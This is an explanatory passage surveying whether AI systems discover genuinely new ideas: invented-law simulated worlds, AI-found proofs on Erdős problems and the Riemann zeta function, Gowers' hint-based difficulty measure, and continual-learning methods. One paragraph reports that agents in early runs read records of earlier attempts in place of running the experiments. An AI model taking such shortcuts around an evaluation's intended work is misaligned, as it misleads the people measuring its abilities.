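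The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues offers Zahavy some support, because the model predicted planets' positions accurately without finding Newton's law. But it was trained only to predict positions, which didn't require finding a law. Hla's results also support Zahavy, though a model with 3.29 billion weights and 22 billion tokens of training text would struggle with relativity even if it had read about it. Qwen's failure on Strassen's algorithm raises the same problem, which a modern twin could help to solve. If the twin can't work through relativity after reading a textbook, the vintage model's failure to invent the theory is no evidence about creativity.

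So Zahavy's prediction has not had a fair test, because nobody seems to have trained a vintage model at close to the scale of the leading systems. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but they had read the existing literature first. There may be too little old text to run a full-scale Einstein test with ordinary pretraining. A vintage model might go further by writing its own study notes, as Lin and colleagues' models did, and by practicing on math problems whose answers a program can check.

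Even Einstein combined his own ideas with existing mathematics to develop general relativity. Bernhard Riemann had worked on the mathematics of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Einstein learned about it from a friend, Marcel Grossmann. An AI system that passed the test would probably also combine an idea of its own with tools it had read about. Most of its other thinking might stay the same, as Benson-Tilsen suspects is true of people who learn quantum mechanics.

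### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can test the largest existing models on new discoveries by making up the facts to be discovered. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) did this at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. They built five simulated worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth, so knowledge of real science could be misleading. Each also had three to six made-up instruments for acting on the world or measuring it.

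Albert, the system that explored these worlds, consisted of several copies of a language model with different jobs. One made the first observations. Then a "theorist" proposed several hypotheses and experiments to test them, a "director" chose which to pursue, and a "technician" carried out the experiment. A "chronicler" summarized old results when they became too long for the context. The process stopped when the director decided that it had found all the rules, or after 24 hours at most.

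In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, and some of those rules were missed by every model that Rowstron and Chadha tried. If each world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. The test dates from June 2026, and scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so newer models may well do better.

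These scores are somewhat generous because they count only the best of three runs in each world and don't penalize false rules. Still, the models can't have read the rules, which Rowstron and Chadha invented and kept secret. They had to form hypotheses, design experiments and give up ideas that failed. This counts against the view that models can only repeat what they have read, and it looks a good deal like the kind of abduction that Zahavy says they lack.

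In early runs, some agents found records of previous attempts and tried to learn from them instead of doing the experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to separate the runs. They don't regard reading the records as cheating, since old results are useful evidence to anyone who wants to solve the problem. But it suggests that a capable system that can either read an answer or work it out will often choose to read it because, as Lenat and Feigenbaum said, reading is faster.

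The test can't show whether the models formed any new concepts, because an unfamiliar rule may still use familiar ideas. If objects in some world attracted each other more strongly as they moved apart, for example, the physics would be strange, but a model could describe it with the ordinary concepts of force and distance. Because the rules are secret, outsiders can't judge how far they depart from what people already think. In the web version of the report, ARIA mentions the old complaint that models can't come up with categories or hypotheses "against the canon", says it isn't sure the complaint is right, and asks for experiments that could decide it. ARIA also worries that worlds designed with the help of language models may be easier for language models to understand.

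A harder version could include a hidden quantity that none of the instruments measures and that doesn't correspond to anything in human science. The rules would look complicated and full of exceptions until someone thought of that quantity, and then they would look simple, much as the motions of the planets became simpler once Newton had the concept of mass. To check whether a model had formed the concept, researchers could give it a new instrument or a different kind of task in the same world, where the hidden quantity would help but memorized exceptions would not.

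## Where the ideas in AI's mathematical discoveries came from

Mathematics has thousands of questions without published answers, so researchers don't have to invent a world to find them. If a language model solves a problem that really was open, it can't have copied the solution from a text. But the solution may consist almost entirely of ideas the model has read.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss a spectrum suggested by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training text. Toward the other end, it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to genuine research. Solutions are hard to place on this spectrum because even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and experts can take a long time to work out whether an idea is new.

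### Problems that only looked open

The first successes came mostly from finding solutions that people had already published. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems when he died in 1996, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks them on a website. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about problem 339, which seemed too easy to still be open, and ChatGPT pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and a colleague then used it to find old solutions to nine more problems, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089. By early 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved list, mostly through searches like these.

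An AI system's answer can be mistaken for a discovery when the problem has already been solved. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333 by itself. A few hours later, another user of the Erdős problems website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. In January, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had more success with problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* also describes a project led by Google DeepMind that went through 700 problems listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten published solutions to nine more.

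In early 2026, Tao noticed that the more of the work AI had done on these results, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. AI had solved some problems alone, but with short arguments that mostly followed a standard technique, and people often found a very similar argument in the literature. It had also improved existing solutions, for example by turning a partial solution into a full one. More novel solutions came from people who worked closely with AI tools and used them for key steps. In the hardest papers, people had done the mathematics in mostly traditional ways and used AI for tasks such as programming and finding references.

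This pattern didn't last long. In April 2026, Price got ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people who had tried the problem began by translating it into probability. ChatGPT worked with the whole numbers directly, though Tao noticed that its proof implicitly connected them to probability. A model that was only imitating earlier attempts would have started with the translation, so its direct approach is modest evidence of a new idea. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who had been unimpressed by the earlier solutions, called this one "reasonably interesting".

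### From a grid to a tower of number fields

The next month, an internal OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's best-known questions. If you place *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points in a line give 8 such pairs, and nine in a square grid give 12.

Erdős found a better way to use a grid. Two grid points with a horizontal gap *a* and a vertical gap *b* are √(*a*² + *b*²) apart. A distance of 5 therefore occurs in 12 directions, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and a distance of √65 occurs in 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Erdős chose a number that is the sum of two squares in a great many ways, then shrank the grid until that distance became 1. The number of pairs is then about

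*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts came to agree.

The model's improvement is easier to follow if each grid point stands for a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system some primes split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Each choice between a prime's two factors doubles the number of directions, so *t* different primes give 4 · 2*ᵗ* directions. To get more directions, Erdős had to use more and larger primes, which made the distance longer relative to the grid spacing, so he also needed more points.

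The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number field, which is a number system that extends the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is how many fractions it takes to write down one of its numbers. Numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are fractions, take two, so their field has degree 2. In a field of very high degree, a single prime such as 101 can split into many factors. One prime then gives as many choices as a long list of primes did before, and the number of directions grows exponentially with the degree.

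Numbers from such a field form a grid in a space with many dimensions. The construction takes the grid points in a limited region of this space and projects them onto a plane by keeping only two of their coordinates. The chosen directions have a length of exactly 1 in the plane, so two points separated by one of them end up exactly 1 apart.

These grids usually become sparser as the degree rises, which can cancel the gain. The model used existing theorems to avoid this. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of number fields in which the sparseness stays bounded. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split at every level of a tower. A counting argument similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh then guarantees enough directions. This gives at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where *δ* is a positive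 constant. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

### Why nobody had tried it

After OpenAI asked them to check the proof, Alon, Bloom and colleagues traced its ideas in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026). They found that mathematicians had already used towers of number fields to design codes and pack spheres, which are problems that already involve many dimensions. The new step was to let the degree of the number fields grow without limit for a question about the flat plane.

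Sawin explains that this step was hard to see because replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one gives essentially the same bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of ever larger systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, had looked for a counterexample using number fields. He had thought of letting their degree increase, but found the idea intimidating because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

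Bloom lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet in order to find the construction:

1. They spend significant time on the problem.
2. They seriously try to disprove the conjecture, even though Erdős often said he believed it.
3. They think it is worth generalizing Erdős's grid to other number fields, and spend a long time trying.
4. They know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory that deals with these towers, to see that existing results finish the job.

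Bloom attributes the model's success to great patience and wide technical knowledge. Its written reasoning fits this description. According to Arul Shankar, the model spent most of its effort looking for counterexamples, went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, and became methodical once it reached the right one. At one point its reasoning included the idea that fields of enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". However, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that the outside mathematicians saw only an edited version of this reasoning.

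Experts disagreed about how original the proof was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Shankar thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who studied the model's counterexample would have found one themselves if they had spent as long looking. But she added that nobody would have had a reason to assemble them without the model's proof.

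These views are compatible if a new combination of old ideas can be original. The model learned the theorems by reading and decided to use them on this problem through its own search. This resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, except that the model also had to choose how large the primes and the region should be and then prove that everything worked together. The result is also good evidence that the model had integrated what it had read about class field theory, because it used number fields even though the question didn't mention them.

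Wood points out that the model's paper left out closely related work that the model was in some sense "familiar" with. When a person leaves out such a reference, other mathematicians assume that the person didn't know about the work and had the idea independently. That assumption fails for a system that has probably read nearly everything, so we can't tell from a missing citation whether the model created an idea or read it.

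### Two-thirds of the zeros

A result that Anthropic announced in August 2026 is much better documented. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of the function's relevant zeros, the points where its value is zero, lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. An unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

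Claude's proof combines three bodies of published work. The first is a set of techniques for studying the zeros that Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973, which assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. The second is a paper by Aryan, followed by several by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, that removed this assumption. The third is a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

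The new step was to treat all the zeros together in one mathematical object, a quadratic form. In this form, zeros on the line produce positive directions and zeros off the line produce negative ones. Claude then used an inequality that limits the number of directions by means of two totals. A simple inequality of this kind says that if some numbers have a positive sum *S*₁, and their squares have the sum *S*₂, then at least

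*S*₁² / *S*₂

of the numbers are positive. For 3, 2, 1 and −1, the sum is 5 and the sum of the squares is 15, which gives 25/15, or about 1.67. At least two of the numbers must therefore be positive, and you can know this from the totals without seeing the numbers themselves. Anthropic describes the decisive step as having the courage to handle the positive and negative directions at the same time.

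Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had started the work by telling Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement. Afterward, the copies downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result.

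Most of the ingredients of this proof therefore came from reading, but one important step seems to have come from Claude. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one. The account of how Claude found it comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, but the company also published detailed transcripts, so outsiders can check it.

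In this case and others, what a model had read may also have held it back. Anthropic suggests that Claude doubted at first that it could make progress because it had learned from its training text that open problems are hard and AI models are limited. Similarly, Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, and did better when they made the problem sound easier than it was.

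Reading more while attempting a problem may not help AI systems much. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an experiment on open conjectures in which AI agents that could consult a large offline collection of mathematics papers did no better than agents with only basic tools. The models may have already learned the useful techniques in training, or those conjectures may not have depended on the literature.

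### Human plans and machine steps

When an expert works with a model for weeks, it becomes harder to say who had which idea. In September 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that equations for an idealized fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow breaks down after a finite time. Tao (2026) explains that they built on a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The strategy repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow and lets the slower motion amplify each new set until those ripples dominate. Earlier work with this strategy had needed a rougher force. Humans devised the plan, and AI contributed significantly to the arguments that removed this limitation.

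On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*), and has no ordinary paper. The Lean community confirmed the next day that the proof is correct.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's own statement, the main source for who contributed what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, one of which was already new. He then led Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

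Alpöge gives one example of what Claude added. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. To limit the number of solutions *N* of an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, repeated *m* times. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so

*N* ≤ *D* / *m*

If *D* is 100 and each zero repeats 10 times, there can be no more than 10 solutions. The repeats make the method powerful, and mathematicians normally produce them with derivatives. But there is no ordinary way to take the derivative of a whole number, so a proof for the real problem needed a substitute. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of operations called theta lifts, in which each link replaces one repeat. Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, or a thousand links for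 a sum with a million terms. Alpöge says that Claude made dozens of contributions as surprising as this.

Another AI system supplied part of the starting point. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins with a version of Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the finished proof on November 16. The work therefore drew on old human mathematics, a recent idea published by OpenAI, Alpöge's plan and Claude's own suggestions. Alpöge says he isn't an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used, so even he may not be able to say exactly where each idea came from.

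For now, other mathematicians can't trace the ideas either. Experts told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the outline in Alpöge's statement made no sense to them. The magazine's reporter thought this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes other reactions. On a first look, Tao thought the proof drew on much of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectured and proved links between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it used most of the number theory of the past 50 years. If they are right, Claude could hardly have contributed to this proof without reading an enormous amount. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects it will take years to extract the ideas.

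### Results with little record of their origin

In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to calculate where each point goes. For example, the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) bends the plane without changing areas, and (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial map changes areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it. The counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions, and anyone can check it by calculating the factor and finding two points that land in the same place. Tao wrote that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. So Claude was probably guided by some idea, but it's impossible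 to tell from the formula alone whether that idea was new.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2*ⁿ* attempts. The hypothesis allowed for faster methods, but held that their worst-case time must still grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model had found the core algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. These proofs make it easier to see which steps the result needs, but not how the models came up with them. Since two companies' models refuted the hypothesis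 in the same month, the necessary ideas may have been closer to the existing literature than most experts had thought.

The newest result of this kind is too recent to judge, because experts have had hardly any time to work out which parts are new. On December 4, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model constructs "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. These spheres disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and Lean has checked the main result.

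The October collection from OpenAI is the largest body of results, covering 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and with summaries of the model's attempts. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to the "clever new ideas" in these papers and expects mathematicians to do many new things with those ideas once they understand them. At the time, mathematicians did not yet understand most of them.

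Even a readable paper can be a poor guide to the ideas behind a checked proof. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of real fluids. They found that the proof checked in Lean did not correspond to the written one. Someone looking for the origin of the key idea in the written proof could therefore be studying the wrong argument.

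### How many hints a proof needs

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, has proposed a way to compare the difficulty of proofs that could also help with questions of origin. In his part of the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Gowers imagines giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct a proof. The hints are written in bits, each of which settles one yes-or-no question. Without any hints, the expert could try every possible sequence of *k* bits, and there are 2*ᵏ* of those. The difficulty is therefore roughly

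2*ᵏ* + *t*

where *k* is the length of the hints and *t* is the time it takes to finish the proof after receiving them.

Suppose two proofs both have a *t* of 1,000. If the first needs 10 bits of hints, its difficulty is 1,024 + 1,000 = 2,024. If the second needs 30 bits, its difficulty is 1,073,742,824. The second proof is about 530,000 times as hard to find, although it takes no longer to finish once the expert has the hints.

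Experts have already read the literature, so a hint such as "look up this theorem" adds very little to *k*. Most of *k* therefore measures what the literature doesn't supply, and a large *k* means that whoever found the proof had to create a lot. But *k* depends on which expert is chosen. A specialist in plane geometry might need many more hints for the unit distance construction than a number theorist would.

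Gowers thinks an expert would need only a short set of hints to find the construction. The first would be to look for a counterexample. This hint takes one bit because the only alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers says it should count for more, since nearly everyone believed the conjecture. One way to measure a hint is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the expert gave to the suggestion beforehand. If an expert thought there was a 1 in 32 chance that the conjecture was false, the hint is worth 5 bits. The expert would then need a hint to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested another, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small.

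The formula also shows how much a model can gain just by trying many ideas. Claude's 650 failed ideas on the Riemann hypothesis correspond to a blind search through a little over 9 bits. A million attempts would cover about 20 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of attempts needed. Blind search would therefore be impractical for a proof that needs 30 or 40 bits of hints. If a model finds such a proof without help, it must be good at choosing which ideas to try first.

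### Whether later results overtook the contrast

Gowers compared the unit distance disproof with a proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that nearly settled another of Erdős's problems, about how few different distances *n* points can have. Guth and Katz brought unexpected tools into the subject, and mathematicians went on to solve many other problems with them. Gowers guessed that an expert would need far more hints to find their proof than to find the unit distance construction. When he first heard about OpenAI's result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether human mathematics would soon be over. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky.

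In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) noted in August that nearly all of the most famous problems AI had solved were still ones it had solved with counterexamples. These included a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the first example of a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic structure that specialists had long looked for. He also pointed out that the category is hard to define. Vinogradov's theorem says that all sufficiently large odd numbers are sums of three primes. A logician could describe proving it as discovering a single number, the point beyond which the statement holds, but no mathematician would call this a counterexample.

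By October, counterexamples had become a minority of AI's mathematical discoveries. Leech and colleagues counted 78 among the 372 problems, or 21%, and most of the rest were proofs or disproofs of general statements. OpenAI's model also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros out of a strip instead of placing them all on a line. Experts have analyzed this proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed a month later.

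It is less clear whether AI can find proofs that need very long hints. The length of the Riemann proof isn't evidence that it can, because even an enormous proof can need few hints if each step follows naturally from the one before. The suggestion about √*X* links would fit in one sentence, though it may have been surprising enough to count as many bits. Alpöge also gave Claude some of the hints by choosing the two ideas and the setting in which to combine them. The quasi-Riemann proof would be a better test if OpenAI explained how much guidance its model had received.

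Adamczewski and Bloom tried to test models on problems whose solutions would probably contain important new ideas. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, and five models made one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four models solved none. Having to write proofs in Lean made the test harder, and OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger systems that did not take part. Still, the result suggests that even very good models at the time rarely found such ideas on a modest budget.

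The same measure should apply to people, and few human proofs need long hints either. Gowers made this point himself in May, when he also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would not look easy in hindsight. Events in the autumn support that bet, though mathematicians can't yet say how many hints those solutions needed.

### Solving problems and building theories

Mathematicians also invent definitions, ask new questions and build theories that make old problems easier. Litt says that many people in his field, algebraic geometry, work on long research programs more than on single problems, and that well-known questions there seldom have a short, clever answer. A new theory can change how people think about a whole field, as symbolic algebra did. That is closer to Benson-Tilsen's idea of a system-wide change than a new proof, which adds one element to mathematics.

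Settling a question may even make it harder to build a theory. Tao (2026) wrote in September about whether the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Engineers already know from experience when they can trust these equations, so the answer has little practical use. Mathematicians valued the question because they expected to learn so much from working on it. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution would arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Once the answer was known, people would have less reason to develop the methods they had hoped to gain from finding it.

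The unit distance disproof is a more encouraging example. Bloom thought it taught mathematicians something about geometry, though probably less than a proof of the conjecture would have, because it brought no new geometric tools. Soon afterward, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which said that for any set of numbers, either the sums or the products of its members must take very many different values. The model's solution led to further work, but people simplified it and found the new use for it.

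In his May remarks, Gowers guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. An announcement by Alpöge in December, of proofs of a long list of major problems in number theory, may be an early sign of this. In *The Singularity*, Peter Woit (2026), a mathematician at Columbia, quotes Alpöge's explanation that the key was finding "the right definition, at which point everything was ready". Alpöge expects other mathematicians to revise their own definitions in response. A definition that did all this would be a much larger contribution than one new theorem. But Woit could not find it in any readable form on December 8, so other mathematicians could not yet judge how new it was, or whether it had come from Claude, Alpöge or both.

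## How a new finding becomes part of the model

A language model that works out why a program keeps crashing loses the answer when the session ends, because its weights have not changed. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release and build on what it learned earlier.

A finding can outlast the session if someone saves it in a file, gives the model a new word for it, or changes the model's weights. Changing the weights can integrate the finding most fully, but it can also do the most damage to the model's existing knowledge.

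### Notes for the next session

Many AI agents write memory files, which the software around the model adds to the context of later sessions. The model then has to recognize when a note is relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Claude ignored a stray note about apples, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

Notes also leave things out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained in 2025 that a coding agent would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because its summary of the session didn't explain why they had made the change. When Patel wrote essays with a model, it began to make good suggestions after seeing how he rewrote its first few paragraphs. It lost this sense of his style when the session ended. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replied that Patel could start each session with well-chosen examples. That would probably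 work for a writing style, because a few paragraphs are enough to show it.

Patel's later example is harder to answer. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it once, writes notes for the next student and leaves. However long the line is, no student will play well on the first try. The example favors his argument because playing the saxophone, like riding a bicycle, is a physical skill that is hard to put into words. The reason a program crashed is easy to write in a note. How much a model loses between sessions therefore depends on how much of what it learned can be put into words.

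A memory file is close to what Benson-Tilsen calls ectosystemic. It stays outside the model, and their only connection is that the model can read it.

### A new word in a frozen model

Benson-Tilsen's example of endosystemic novelty is a new word in a language. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a new word, almost literally, to the small language model Gemma-3-4B. They froze all the model's weights, gave it one extra token with its own vector, and trained only that vector.

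To teach the model a word for one-sentence answers, they added "Give me a … answer" to 700 ordinary questions, with the new word in the gap, and paired each question with one-sentence replies. Gradient descent then adjusted the vector until it made such replies likely. They measured success as the share of the gap that the word closed:

(score with the new word − original score) / (score of the training examples − original score)

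Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. Across seven concepts, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers, this method closed 92% of the gap on average. Putting ten examples in the context instead was far less effective with this model.

Gemma could also describe what some of the words meant, though nobody had trained it to. Its descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average when the researchers used them in place of the new words. One synonym it suggested for the one-sentence word was "lack", which makes no sense to a person. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model. Models seem to share some understanding of what words mean that dictionaries don't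 record.

The new word is added without changing the old ones, so this is a very clear case of endosystemic novelty. But in most cases Gemma gained a word for something it could already do, such as writing short or flattering answers. It also couldn't write the word, because the researchers allowed the token only in its input. A person who could understand a word but never say it or think with it would have only partly integrated it.

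### Training on what worked

Developers can change more than a single vector by training a model on its own successes. Expert iteration, the method AlphaGo Zero used to learn, does this in rounds, with each improved version of the system producing the attempts used to train the next version.

AlphaProof does something similar while working on a single hard problem, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). The system itself generates a great many variants of the problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, tries to prove or disprove them, and trains on the proofs that pass the computer check. This training updates its weights, and it then returns to the original problem with the updated weights. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems with two or three days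 of such training for each.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model learns to write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes on it. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on each set, then tests the copies on questions about the passage without showing them the passage. The model is rewarded for the notes that produced the best copies, so it gradually learns which kinds of notes it can learn from. This raised its accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and its notes worked better than those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In principle, a model could rewrite any part of itself this way, including the tools around it, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that there are so many possible changes that it is hard to construct and test them.

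Many tasks have no reliable check. A website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, therefore trained a model on the results of its own actions. They started from recordings of experts doing tasks such as booking a flight. At each step, the model proposed other actions, and a program carried them out and recorded the results, such as the error message after an invalid date. They then trained the model to predict these results, or to explain why the expert's choice was better. Both methods beat plain imitation of the experts in all eight test environments. This is a small version of the learning from experience that Silver and Sutton call for, though the exploration still started from the experts' recorded steps.

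A model can also learn from criticism, but it can easily learn only to use criticism when it is given. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model on pairs of attempts with a critique in between. The second attempts improved, but the first hardly changed. First attempts improved once the researchers trained the model to give the corrected answer without seeing the critique.

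### One full cycle

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turned this idea into a general method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. In one experiment, they used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the training data of their model, Qwen2.5-7B, had ended. The articles came to about 200,000 tokens, and the researchers prepared questions about them. Each cycle went like this:

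1. Generate: the model answers a question, such as which regions the Myanmar earthquake affected, with nothing else in its context.
2. Check: a second copy of the model, with the relevant material in its context, gives its own probability for every token that the first copy wrote.
3. Train: the first copy's weights change so that its probabilities move toward those of the second.
4. Test: after many cycles, the model answers new questions without the material.

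If the first copy gave a token the probability *p* and the informed copy gives it *q*, the token in effect earns the reward

*r* = ln(*q*/*p*)

Suppose the first copy gave "Mandalay" a probability of 0.05 and the informed copy gives it 0.90. The reward is 2.89, which makes "Mandalay" more likely. A wrong city whose probability falls from 0.30 to 0.01 gets a reward of −3.40. Nobody has to write a program that recognizes correct answers, because the model can score its own answer once it is given the facts.

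| How the model got the information | Every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No access to it | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, are the best test of integration because they don't mention the disasters. With self-distillation, a model with the text in its weights did almost as well as one with the text in context. In most earlier experiments, it had done much worse. The facts were simple and the collection was small, so the method may not work as well on a whole library.

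On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The perfect score isn't surprising, because each demonstration showed the answer to the question. Shenfeld and colleagues found better evidence that the informed copy wasn't just copying when they read 50 of its solutions and saw sound reasoning in all of them. After training, the model also did better than before at every number of attempts up to 128, so it had not merely become more consistent at things it could already do. Yue and colleagues had found only that kind of improvement with reinforcement learning.

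Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used the same method with ordinary conversations, where the extra information is the user's next message. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the model can use the complaint to identify which words it should have left out. Training on 14,000 real conversations brought mostly small gains. Qwen3-8B's score on a general test of helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on that test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard math and programming prompts. The models mostly learned what people want from an answer, which is useful but far from a new scientific idea.

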